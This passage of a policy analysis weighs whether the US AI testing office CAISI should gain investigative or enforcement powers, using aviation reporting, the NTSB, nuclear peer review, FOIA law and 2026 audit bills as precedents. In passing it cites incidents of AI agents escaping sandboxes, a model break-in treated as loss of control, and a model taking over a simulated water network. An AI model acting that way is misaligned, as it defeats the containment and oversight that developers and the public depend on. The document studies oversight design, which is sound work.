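Neither country has yet shown that the split works. Better evidence would be developers still giving the Korean institute more than the law requires after the ministry had ordered one of them to improve its safety work on a frontier model. Adding penalties in Japan might reveal less, because its institute had so little access to frontier models to lose. CAISI would risk losing more, because American developers already give it unreleased models and versions without safeguards.

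## Accident investigators who can demand evidence but cannot punish

American aviation has had advisers working alongside an enforcer for 50 years, an arrangement Japan and South Korea have only just adopted. Pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which can't punish them, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces the rules. After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can demand evidence, but it can't fine anyone or issue rules. Since 2002, NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has had similar powers to investigate building failures.

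### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots. It also told the FAA, according to *Nuclear-Power-Safety Reporting System* (Finlayson and Ims, 1983), a study of aviation's experience for the nuclear regulator. The warning didn't reach other airlines because there was no established way to pass it on. So the accident that led to the reporting system came from a failure to spread information, not from a company hiding something from its regulator.

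The FAA began collecting reports of hazards itself at the end of April 1975. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975) promised that the agency would not discipline anyone involved in a violation if one of them reported it within five days, except for crimes, accidents, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The FAA would also keep a reporter's name secret on written request, as far as the law allowed. Most aviation organisations opposed the programme, and it got little response. The FAA then asked NASA to receive and analyse the reports, and NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

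People filing a report write their name and telephone number on a strip at the top of the form. NASA first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA sends it, with the name, to the Justice Department or the NTSB. Otherwise, an analyst may call the person with questions. NASA then removes the strip and returns it, stamped with the date, as a receipt, keeping no copy. Analysts also delete the names of other people, companies and aircraft, and NASA later destroys the original report. In the first three months, about 99% of people filing reports gave enough detail for NASA to contact them (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*). Their trust seems to have been justified, since NASA has received more than 1.4 million reports without ever revealing who sent one.

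A regulation forbids the FAA from using these reports, or anything derived from them, to punish anyone, again with exceptions for crimes and accidents. People propose a similar firewall for CAISI. If the FAA learns of the same violation from someone else, such as another pilot, it offers a waiver that spares the reporter a fine or a suspended licence.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out the waiver's limits. The violation must have been inadvertent, and it can't involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person is unfit to fly. The reporter must have a clean record for the previous five years and have sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it. The FAA can still record that the violation happened, which will count against the pilot next time.

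NASA can't correct hazards either, so it alerts whoever can. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, describes a pilot's report that Las Vegas controllers had directed the flight at 3,500 feet, on a moonless night, through an area where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. It was the second such report. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures. In the first three months, NASA sent 130 alerts and got 108 replies, 70 of which said that someone had fixed the problem or was going to.

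### What the protection costs

The original waiver was more generous, and in 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish it. Bond told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that the waiver had prevented another 116. At least one airline had handed its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond also thought the FAA learned little new from the reports.

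If Bond's count was right, the waiver blocked about a quarter of the FAA's possible cases against airline pilots. That is a large share, but the FAA was partly to blame. A congressman who examined the figures found that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA hadn't asked NASA within 45 days whether anyone had filed a report. The effect was also smaller across aviation as a whole. In a sample of the FAA's enquiries from 1978, fewer than 6% matched a report.

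The two sides compromised. The waiver now protects only the person who reports, not everyone involved, and it excludes anyone with a recent violation. Reynard, who ran ASRS, thinks the compromise probably saved the system, because the FAA would otherwise have ended the waiver (*The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*). Reynard considered the ban on using reports essential, but thought a reporting system could conceivably work without the waiver.

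### Did fear of the FAA keep reports down?

People who think a regulator can't get candid information often cite ASRS. NASA's *ASRS*, the agency's case for confidential reporting, says the FAA recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. Eisenbraun adds that reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over, a figure from testimony to Congress.

The tenfold rise is hard to check because none of these accounts gives the number of reports the FAA received. NASA got 1,464 in its first three months, or nearly 490 a month, so if the claim is right, the FAA was getting about 50 a month. The FAA's programme also had very little time to attract reports. Its reporting forms weren't due until about 27 May 1975, NASA's proposal dates from June, and the two agencies signed their agreement on 15 August. Some pilots who would eventually have reported to the FAA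 may never have heard of its programme, or may have decided to wait for NASA's.

The waiver can't explain the rise, because the FAA had offered nearly the same one in 1975. But several other things changed along with who received the reports. NASA removed names routinely, not only on request. The main pilots' and controllers' organisations got seats on an oversight committee, and they agreed to recommend the system to their members after the FAA agreed to leave out the names of airlines and the makes of aircraft. Any of these changes could have brought in more reports, even from people who weren't afraid of punishment.

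People also distrusted the FAA because of an earlier study of near misses between aircraft. According to Eisenbraun, those who supplied the data believed that the FAA had manipulated some of it and left some out. A promise not to punish pilots wouldn't have answered the complaint that the agency was protecting its own policies. CAISI could face the same complaint even without the power to punish, particularly if the White House decides which of its findings to publish.

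The earlier near-miss programme, which ran from 1968 to 1971, does not settle the matter because the sources disagree about it. Eisenbraun writes that reports fell dramatically when the FAA withdrew its promise of immunity after about a year. Finlayson and Ims write that pilots were apathetic because they never had much confidence in the promise. Fear of punishment matters in both accounts, but they differ on how well the regulator's promise worked while it lasted.

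The change of 1979 is a better test, because NASA kept collecting the reports and only the protection from penalties shrank. ASRS had received about 17,000 reports by then, roughly 5,000 a year. Finlayson and Ims give a later total of more than 32,000, which implies 4,000 to 5,500 a year after the change, depending on when they took their count. There may have been a small drop, but this could also reflect the government's dismissal of more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers in 1981, since controllers had been sending in over 40% of the reports. Reporting did not collapse, which supports Reynard's view that the waiver matters less than the ban on using reports.

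Fear of the FAA was probably one of the main reasons for the poor start. The FAA wrote in 1975 that people weren't reporting incidents because they feared enforcement. But the figures can't separate the effect of that fear from the effects of the short trial, the missing endorsements and the suspicion about data.

Reports have since grown to 106,087 in 2023, and NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives a total of over 2.3 million. NASA now takes reports online and receives many through airlines' own reporting programmes, so the growth doesn't show that pilots have become 20 times as willing to report. NASA also warns that voluntary reports aren't a representative sample, so a rise in reports of a hazard doesn't mean it has become more common.

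### The National Transportation Safety Board

ASRS depends on volunteers, but the NTSB can demand evidence. Congress created the Board inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and made it fully independent with the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974. It needed independence because its investigators may have to criticise the department's own agencies. The FAA, for example, runs air traffic control and approves aircraft designs, so it may have contributed to a crash.

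The Board's investigators can enter the site of an accident, test the wreckage, copy records and subpoena witnesses. If someone ignores a subpoena, the Board can ask a federal court to enforce it. A company can therefore get into trouble for withholding evidence, but the Board can't punish it for what the evidence shows. In the disclosure model, this leaves a company worse off if it stays silent, but not much worse off if it is honest.

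The FAA can still take action against companies over what the Board finds, and relatives of the dead can sue them. Federal law bars anyone suing for damages from using the Board's report on an accident, which keeps its conclusions about the cause out of court. But the Board's rules treat its investigators' factual reports separately, and courts admit those. This protection is much narrower than the one ASRS gives pilots.

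The Board has a small staff for the work it does, so it relies on the companies' expertise. It usually invites the manufacturer, the airline and the unions to join an investigation as "parties", but excludes their lawyers and insurers. Anthropic's engineers helped CAISI's testers in a similar way, except that the Board can subpoena evidence if it needs to. It can also limit a party's role. In 2024, after a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight, the Board cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation because the company had discussed the case with reporters.

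The same investigation showed that legal powers don't guarantee quick answers. Two months after the accident, the Board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that Boeing still hadn't supplied the names of the 25 people on its door team. Boeing supplied them after the hearing. It also said it could find no record of the work on the panel, and a subpoena doesn't help if no record was made.

When an investigation ends, the Board can only recommend changes. If a recommendation goes to the Secretary of Transportation, the department has 90 days to reply in writing and explain any refusal. By the Board's own count, recipients have adopted about four in five of its recommendations. That is a very good record for a body that can't give orders, but the figure doesn't measure how long adoption took, and the Board also accepts alternatives it thinks will work.

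The best-known of the Board's long-delayed recommendations is positive train control, which brakes a train automatically if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast. The Board first called for something like it after two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969. Railways objected to the cost, and their regulator, which could have required the system, doubted that the benefits justified it. In September 2008 a commuter train in California ran a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The next month Congress required the system on the main lines, and the railways finished installing it at the end of 2020. By the Board's count, the system would have prevented more than 150 accidents over those five decades, in which about 300 people died.

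So even a respected investigator with a regulator to advise can take half a century to get its advice adopted. If CAISI gave a developer similar advice, there would usually be no regulator to act on it, and the developer might replace the model several times before Congress acted.

### NIST's own power to demand evidence

NIST isn't a regulator, but it can compel evidence when it investigates building failures. After the World Trade Center collapsed in 2001, the first engineers to study the collapse had no legal authority to demand evidence. They had trouble getting the buildings' plans, and scrapyards were recycling steel before the engineers could examine it. Congress responded with the National Construction Safety Team Act of October 2002.

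The Act lets NIST's director send a team when a building fails and many people die or easily could have. The team can enter the site, take evidence, inspect records and subpoena witnesses, and the Attorney General can go to court to enforce a subpoena. Congress stated explicitly that the Act doesn't let NIST require anyone to adopt a building standard, code or practice. People suing for damages can't use the team's reports, just as they can't use the NTSB's.

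To encourage candour, Congress also required NIST to keep volunteered safety information confidential if it isn't directly related to the failure and NIST's director finds that disclosure would discourage others from volunteering that kind of information. A builder could then mention a worrying defect in another project without it becoming public. The clause doesn't cover information about the failed building itself, which would worry the builder's lawyers most.

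NIST used the Act for five investigations between 2002 and 2021. They covered the World Trade Center, a nightclub fire that killed 100 people in Rhode Island, the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico, and an apartment block collapse that killed 98 people in Surfside, Florida. Some of the findings changed how people build. After the World Trade Center report, the publishers of the model building code that most American states use added a requirement for an extra staircase in many very tall buildings. The requirement became law where states and cities adopted it.

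It is hard to tell how much the subpoena power helped, since people may hand over documents because they know NIST could demand them. Glenn Corbett, a fire-science professor, complained to Congress in 2005 that NIST had treated the World Trade Center investigation like a research project and waited for information to arrive. An agency of scientists may be reluctant to use its legal powers, and CAISI might be too. NIST is also slow. Its team was still working on the Surfside building collapse more than four years later.

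### What carries over to AI

The construction law is the closest precedent for giving CAISI more power without making it a regulator. Congress could write a similar law for AI incidents, with the same right to demand evidence and the same statement that NIST can't impose standards. NIST's experience at least shows that an agency can have legal powers without writing rules.

Such a law would have helped after the July break-in at Hugging Face, which outsiders could investigate only on OpenAI's terms. A team with NIST's powers to investigate building failures could have questioned staff under subpoena. It would also have needed the right to run the models, just as building investigators need to test the steel after a collapse.

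Outsiders may never hear that AI agents have escaped a sandbox, whereas everyone notices when a tower falls and airlines must notify the NTSB immediately of an accident. An AI investigation law would have to require companies to report incidents and define which escapes and near misses count. Companies would keep quiet about the most useful cases if the definition were too narrow, but one that was too broad would overwhelm a small office with trivial reports.

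An investigator's powers wouldn't help much before a release. In the water utility case, the model has taken over a simulated network, but no real network has failed and nobody has been hurt. A power that applies only after an accident wouldn't let CAISI test the filters in the three weeks before launch. Congress could count a dangerous test result as an incident, but that would amount to compelled access, and it would give companies a reason to avoid running the test.

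ASRS would be hard to copy for AI developers because its anonymity depends on having many possible reporters. A report that a pilot misheard a controller could have come from any of thousands of people. If a report describes hundreds of agents on an unauthorised message board, anyone in the industry can guess which of a few companies it came from, even with every name removed. Protection for AI developers would therefore have to come almost entirely from the ban on using reports as evidence. The ban would also have to bind state governments and private litigants, whom the FAA's regulation doesn't cover.

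Individual engineers resemble pilots more than companies do. At a large developer, outsiders might not be able to tell who wrote a report, although the employer probably could. But pilots want protection from the FAA, which can take away their licences. An engineer has no federal licence to lose and is more likely to fear being sacked or sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. CAISI couldn't promise protection from either without a new law.

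The waiver doesn't transfer either, because CAISI has no penalties to waive. Pilots send their forms to NASA partly because the FAA might otherwise fine them, and the airline that handed out blank forms knew this. So ASRS, which people often cite to show that an adviser gets more candour than a regulator, depends partly on a regulator's power to punish. If Congress wanted the same effect for AI, someone other than CAISI would need that power, along with a rule that reduces the penalty for promptly reporting an honest mistake.

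The lesson of the TWA crash may be the easiest to apply. United's pilots knew about the danger at Dulles, but TWA's didn't. One AI developer may likewise discover how agents escape a common type of sandbox that its competitors still use. CAISI could collect such discoveries, remove as much identifying information as it can and warn the other developers. It needs no power over anyone to do this. Airlines now run their own reporting programmes and mostly support sharing the results with NASA. But NASA warns that a company may suppress information that makes it look bad or helps a competitor, so it thinks the airlines' own programmes aren't enough.

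## Nuclear power: confidential peer review backed by a regulator

American nuclear operators inspect each other's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that keeps its ratings secret and can't fine anyone. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, can fine an operator or shut down its reactors. Both sides of the CAISI debate can therefore cite this arrangement as evidence.

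### How INPO puts pressure on operators

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to police its own standards, in addition to stricter federal ones, and the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), based on interviews with well over a hundred people, reports that each utility behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident, but that operators afterwards saw a badly run plant anywhere as a threat to them all.

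Shared damage can also tempt firms to free-ride, as Lenox pointed out, so INPO needed ways to put pressure on careless operators. In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described INPO's methods while considering it as a model for the oil industry. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the plant, and another week or two on the report.

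INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO announced only the plants that had earned a 1.

The operators' mutual insurer could also see the grades, and it charged top-rated sites less. No operator had ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would have risked losing its cover.

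INPO matched the industry's salaries, which CAISI can't do. The operators funded INPO's 2010 budget of $99 million, nearly ten times what Congress gives CAISI.

### The Peach Bottom shutdown

INPO's inspectors began reporting serious safety problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in December 1984. A year later they had listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in how people did their jobs, according to the *Peach Bottom Chronology* by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chairman that standards were "unacceptably low". In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for a pattern of operator mistakes, and a senior NRC official also wrote to the chairman.

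On 24 March 1987, the NRC's regional office heard that operators had been sleeping in the control room. A week later, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down its one running reactor within 36 hours, according to the agency's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). The other reactor was already off for refuelling.

The oil spill commission writes that INPO's concerns prompted this order. The NRC's account from the time doesn't mention INPO and describes a tip that investigators quickly checked. INPO's warnings may have made the tip easier to believe, but in more than two years they had not been enough to get the plant fixed.

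INPO had more influence once the plant was shut. Philadelphia Electric needed the NRC's permission to restart, and a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned its recovery plan as seriously flawed. Pate called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". The company's president resigned in February 1988, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), and other senior executives lost their jobs. The NRC imposed a $1.25 million fine, its largest until then (Los Angeles Times' *The Nation*, 1989). In April 1989 it let the plant restart, after its staff concluded that the company had dealt with the root causes (Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*).

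The NRC might have struggled to get the same result alone. GAO's *Preventing Problem Plants Requires More Effective NRC Action*, a review by Congress's auditors, found that the NRC had no process for ensuring that operators used competent managers. INPO's members ran nuclear plants and could credibly say that these managers were not up to the job. But the company had to listen because its reactors were shut down. This fits Ayres and Braithwaite's view that persuasion works best when harsher measures can follow.

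In the water utility case, CAISI could do what INPO does and tell the company's executives that their tests of the filters were poor. No federal agency has the NRC's role. The Commerce Department came closest in June 2026 with its export controls, but Anthropic had never needed a licence to run its models.

### Did INPO make plants safer?

Nuclear plants did improve. The oil spill commission reports that over three decades they became more efficient and had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns. It also reports that "collective radiation accident rates" fell to a sixth of their 1980s level, probably meaning workers' collective exposure to radiation, which is one of the things INPO measures. The 1980s are an awkward baseline because INPO already existed then. The commission had heard evidence from Pate and INPO's president at the time, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example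 for safety culture*, so its account isn't entirely independent of INPO.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every nuclear operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare, as King and Lenox could do with chemical companies outside Responsible Care. The government also tightened its rules and enforcement after 1979, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* stresses, and in 1991 the NRC issued a binding rule on maintenance. Operators had a commercial motive too, since a reactor that keeps shutting down loses money. Rees's interviews are good evidence of how managers experienced the pressure, but they can't separate INPO's effect from the NRC's. The two effects may not be separable if operators heeded INPO's criticism partly because the NRC could close a plant.

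AI developers would find peer inspection harder to copy. The oil spill commission worried that oil companies would be reluctant to show rivals their technology, which varied more than nuclear operators' did, and that working together might expose them to antitrust claims. Both worries apply to AI. An inspector from a competitor could learn how a company trains its best model, and Elon Musk's idea of companies "grading each other's homework" would have this problem. CAISI's staff don't work for a competitor, which is a good reason to have a government body do the testing.

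### What the NRC could do with INPO's reports

The NRC could read INPO's evaluations but not base regulatory action on them. Under procedures described in GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), the NRC's inspector at each plant had to read INPO's report and check that the operator had told the NRC about any significant safety problem in it. Inspectors couldn't copy the report or take it away. If the report mentioned a faulty valve, the NRC could ask the operator about the valve or inspect it, but any fine had to be based on what the NRC itself found.

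This firewall let more information reach the regulator than NASA's, which hides the names of pilots and airlines from the FAA. The difference may not have mattered much in practice, because NRC staff couldn't give GAO any example of following up on an INPO evaluation. They said they usually knew about the serious problems already.

INPO told GAO that publicity would make operators less open. It also argued that its reports listed shortcomings that broke no rule, because its standards were higher than the law required. If the public could read these reports, INPO said, operators would become defensive and aim only to meet the legal minimum. CAISI could have the same problem if it published everything its testers would like a company to improve.

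INPO's secrecy meant that people living near nuclear plants might not know about safety problems that the industry knew about. GAO counted about 12 occasions in two years when the NRC decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned operators privately. In 1993 the campaign group Public Citizen compared secret INPO reports with the NRC's public ones. It found problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor made public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*.

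A regulator may also do less if someone else seems to be doing the work. In 1982 the NRC cut one kind of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six, because INPO was carrying out similar ones. But in 1991 GAO found no sign that the NRC was still substituting INPO's inspections for its own.

### Can the public demand volunteered documents?

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. The Act's fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and "confidential" commercial or financial information. From 1974, courts counted information as confidential if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position.

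In 1984 Public Citizen's Critical Mass Energy Project asked the NRC for another set of INPO documents, reports on plant safety problems that might recur elsewhere. INPO had given the NRC copies on condition that it not release them, and the NRC refused the request. The dispute ended in 1992, when the NRC won *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* in the D.C. Circuit by seven votes to four.

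The court kept the 1974 test for information the government compels people to provide. For volunteered information it created an easier test, under which an agency only has to show that the supplier wouldn't customarily make the information public. In a version of the argument from candour, the judges reasoned that a company required to supply information will still supply it after a leak, although perhaps less carefully, whereas a volunteer will probably stop.

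The NRC conceded that it could have compelled operators to produce the reports, but the court treated them as volunteered because the NRC hadn't used that power. Critical Mass objected that agencies and companies could now keep information from the public by agreeing that the company would volunteer it. It alleged that the NRC had dropped a plan for much wider mandatory reporting when INPO offered a voluntary system. The majority replied that the Act doesn't require agencies to use their powers in whatever way makes the most information public.

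Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, dissented. She argued that a company could now make information confidential simply by withholding it long enough to establish a custom, and that these reports would have helped people judge how well the NRC was doing its job. Her second point seems right, and it would apply to CAISI too.

The Supreme Court replaced both tests in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A newspaper had asked for the amounts that individual shops took in food stamps. The court held by six votes to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has assured its privacy. The owner no longer has to show that disclosure would cause competitive harm. The court also saw no good reason for "confidential" to mean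 different things for volunteered and compelled documents. It didn't decide whether the government's assurance is always necessary.

### Test results in CAISI's files

Suppose a journalist asks CAISI for the filter tests that the company in the water utility case volunteered. For CAISI to withhold them, the tests must first count as commercial information. Courts read that term broadly, though the Justice Department's *FOIA Guide 2004 Edition Exemption 4* (2004) describes a court refusing to apply it to data on where endangered owls lived. Tests of a product that a company is about to sell would very likely qualify. If the company has kept the tests private and CAISI has promised to do the same, CAISI can refuse the request.

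It is less clear whether the exemption covers CAISI's own six-in-ten result. The exemption applies to information "obtained from a person", and a measurement made by government staff doesn't obviously fit, unless it would reveal something the company told them in confidence. CAISI might have to rely on another exemption, such as the one for classified information.

Before 2019, a mandatory testing law would have weakened the protection for what companies handed over, because documents submitted under a mandate had to meet a harder standard for confidentiality than those submitted voluntarily. Now the same standard applies to both, and the government's promises matter more. The Justice Department's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* advises agencies that an assurance of confidentiality can be explicit or implied by how they have treated similar information. If an agency tells companies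 in advance that it will publish something, that information is no longer confidential. Congress could therefore require companies to hand over their tests, promise to keep the methods secret and announce that CAISI will publish the scores.

This removes one objection to compelled access, because the exemption lets CAISI refuse to give a company's document to a journalist. But the exemption doesn't stop CAISI from passing the document to the officials who run export controls, or stop them from using it against the company.

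### A firewall with an expiry date

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share signs of cyber attacks, and ways to defend against them, with the government and each other. In return, the law limits how regulators can use what companies share and protects the companies from some lawsuits, antitrust claims and freedom-of-information requests, according to Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*.

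The Act was still in force in early December 2026, but only until the 11th. It first expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since revived it through short extensions. One of these applied retroactively to the original expiry date, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. But a company deciding whether to share information during the gap couldn't have known that it would.

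MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has passed a defence bill that would extend the cyber information-sharing law through 2035. In July the Senate failed to open debate on its own version. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, wants any long renewal to include a provision on speech. A firewall can therefore lapse over an unrelated dispute even when it is written into law and banks and water utilities are asking for its renewal, so a firewall for CAISI would be more convincing without an expiry date.

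The 2015 law probably wouldn't cover most of what CAISI wants to know anyway. If the company's model had found a real flaw in the software that water utilities use, the details might count as information about a cyber threat. The model's success rate against a simulated network probably wouldn't, and neither would its results on a biological test.

Congress would also have to stop companies from abusing a new firewall. If officials could never act on anything a company had volunteered, a company that expected them to demand a damaging result could shield it by volunteering it first. The NRC's procedures avoided this by restricting the use of INPO's report but not the use of the facts in it. Operators still had to report serious problems to the NRC, which could inspect the plant and collect its own evidence. CAISI could protect a volunteered test in the same way if some public body had the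 right to rerun it.

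## Bills to write CAISI into law and license private auditors

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a bill before the US House of Representatives, would bar every level of government from using information a developer shared with CAISI to regulate that developer. It is the most modest of three linked proposals led by Representative Jay Obernolte. The other two would require the largest developers to hire government-licensed private auditors, known as independent verification organisations. One of these would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model.

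### A statute for CAISI

The AI Security and Innovation Act would mostly write CAISI's current job into law. CAISI would stay in NIST, test American models by voluntary agreement, assess foreign ones and support voluntary standards. Its director would get no regulatory or enforcement powers. The bill would rename the office again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The law would expire after five years, so it wouldn't make the office permanent.

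Transformer reports that the bill calls for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST. But the text that the House Science Committee posted before its vote makes the study optional, saying that the Commerce Secretary "may" conduct it.

The bill would give CAISI's director the right to take part in any White House process on AI policy and to send recommendations straight to the National Security Council. This may be its most useful change, and it would cost nothing. CAISI had no such right in June 2026, when officials were deciding whether to block Anthropic's models. The director could also publish CAISI's assessments, but wouldn't have to. The Secretary would appoint the director, and nothing in the bill protects a director from dismissal, so an administration could probably still stop CAISI from publishing.

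Unlike the NRC's procedures, the firewall would protect the facts that a company volunteers, so a company might shield a bad test result by volunteering it. The bill leaves other reporting duties alone, so a regulator could still demand the same result under another law, but there is currently hardly any federal law it could use to do so. It is also unclear whether the firewall covers CAISI's own measurements, such as the six-in-ten result in the water utility case.

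The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice what Congress gave CAISI for 2026 but less than the $26 million that the Institute for Progress thinks a minimal version needs. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. At the committee's vote on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer attributes the $20 million figure to a House rule that keeps bills from authorising more than a set ceiling. CAISI could also hire up to 15 experts at salaries as high as the vice president's, which should help it compete a little with AI companies for staff. The committee approved the bill unanimously, so an advisory CAISI with somewhat more money has support in both parties.

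### Licensing the auditors

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would change CAISI much more. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it in June as a discussion draft. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, authorise $100 million a year for three years, and let CAISI charge fees to auditors and large developers. Any frontier-model developer with annual revenue above $500 million would have to hire an independent verification organisation to audit it every six months. CAISI would license these auditors, approve their methods and revoke the licences of those that did poor work.

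The idea comes from Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for such auditors. Fathom argues that Congress needn't write a testing method into law, because competing auditors can keep improving their methods and the government can revoke the licence of any auditor whose work fails in practice. This is a good answer to the objection that the science of testing is immature.

But someone still has to decide how much risk is too much. Under the draft, a developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. An auditor may be good at estimating whether a model can take over a water utility, but it has no special skill in weighing that danger against the model's usefulness.

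Transformer calls the licensing job "regulator-adjacent". CAISI would regulate auditors but couldn't fine a developer or block a model. The draft would also give it some power over developers, who would have to report serious incidents to CAISI within 15 days. CAISI could order an extra audit of a large developer, read the unredacted reports and refer violations to the Attorney General. A developer's lawyers would have good reason to be careful with such an office, even if its testers had nothing to do with enforcement. Industry critics have already complained of an "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

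The June draft contains the same kind of firewall as the smaller bill, but there it conflicts with CAISI's duty to review audit reports and refer violations for enforcement. The firewall covers whatever companies give CAISI in the course of its listed duties, including this one. On a literal reading, CAISI would therefore have to send the Attorney General evidence that the government couldn't use. Congress could solve this by limiting the firewall to information that companies volunteer.

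The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, avoids most of the problem by leaving CAISI out. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the auditors and receive the reports. If Congress passed both this bill and the AI Security and Innovation Act, CAISI would remain an adviser with a firewall, and a different office would handle audits. That seems much better for CAISI's relations with developers than the June draft. But both offices would answer to the Commerce Secretary, and the separation would weaken if the Under Secretary relied on CAISI's staff to judge the auditors' methods.

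### What an auditor's bad report would compel

The FRONTIER Act would require more of bigger developers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on it by the time of release, including the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments. They would also have to tell the Under Secretary about critical safety incidents within 72 hours of learning about them. Loss of control of a model counts as such an incident, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in.

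Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety plan and pay an outside firm to check each year that they follow it. Only those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending would need a licensed auditor. The auditor would judge whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough, and would report at least every six months. The audits would include models that the company uses only internally, which the White House's pre-release review doesn't cover.

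Suppose the company in the water utility case is one of these very large developers, and its auditor concludes that testing the filters for an afternoon was inadequate. The auditor sends its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company has 14 days to describe what it will do about the recommendations, and the auditor then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must send the auditor's opinion to the Under Secretary. It must also publish a summary of the report and a redacted copy.

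The company could be fined up to $1 million a day for skipping any of these steps or misleading the Under Secretary, but not for rejecting the auditor's advice. The exchange of letters can take all 21 days left before the launch. So the company could reject the advice and still release the model on schedule without breaking the law. The June draft has the same gap. Both texts call for rules on when to mandate "corrective action", so an official might later try to make some advice binding, but neither sets a penalty for ignoring it.

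Publicity would put some pressure on the company, as would the risk of the report being used against it in a lawsuit after an accident. CAISI has less leverage now because it can't require a company to respond to its findings.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor that thinks a catastrophe is imminent would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The penalty for disobeying would be up to $10 million a day. The Act therefore includes a power to block models, but only in emergencies, and CAISI would not hold it. Other bills would go further by requiring government tests before release.

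Anthropic would have had more protection under this procedure than it had in June. The Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A provisional order would lapse within 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing and see the evidence. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it. The developer could challenge a final order in court.

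This would also become the only way for the president or any agency to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would make the export controls on Mythos and Fable harder to repeat, although an administration could try to justify new controls with a different reason, such as keeping technology away from foreign armies.

### State laws and progress in Congress

Both of the larger proposals would override state laws. The June draft would stop states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Trahan's office said this would displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) says frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".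 Illinois had just passed a requirement for outside audits, and IAPP's *A view from DC* says the draft would dramatically expand it. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the current minimum for state legislation into a federal maximum.

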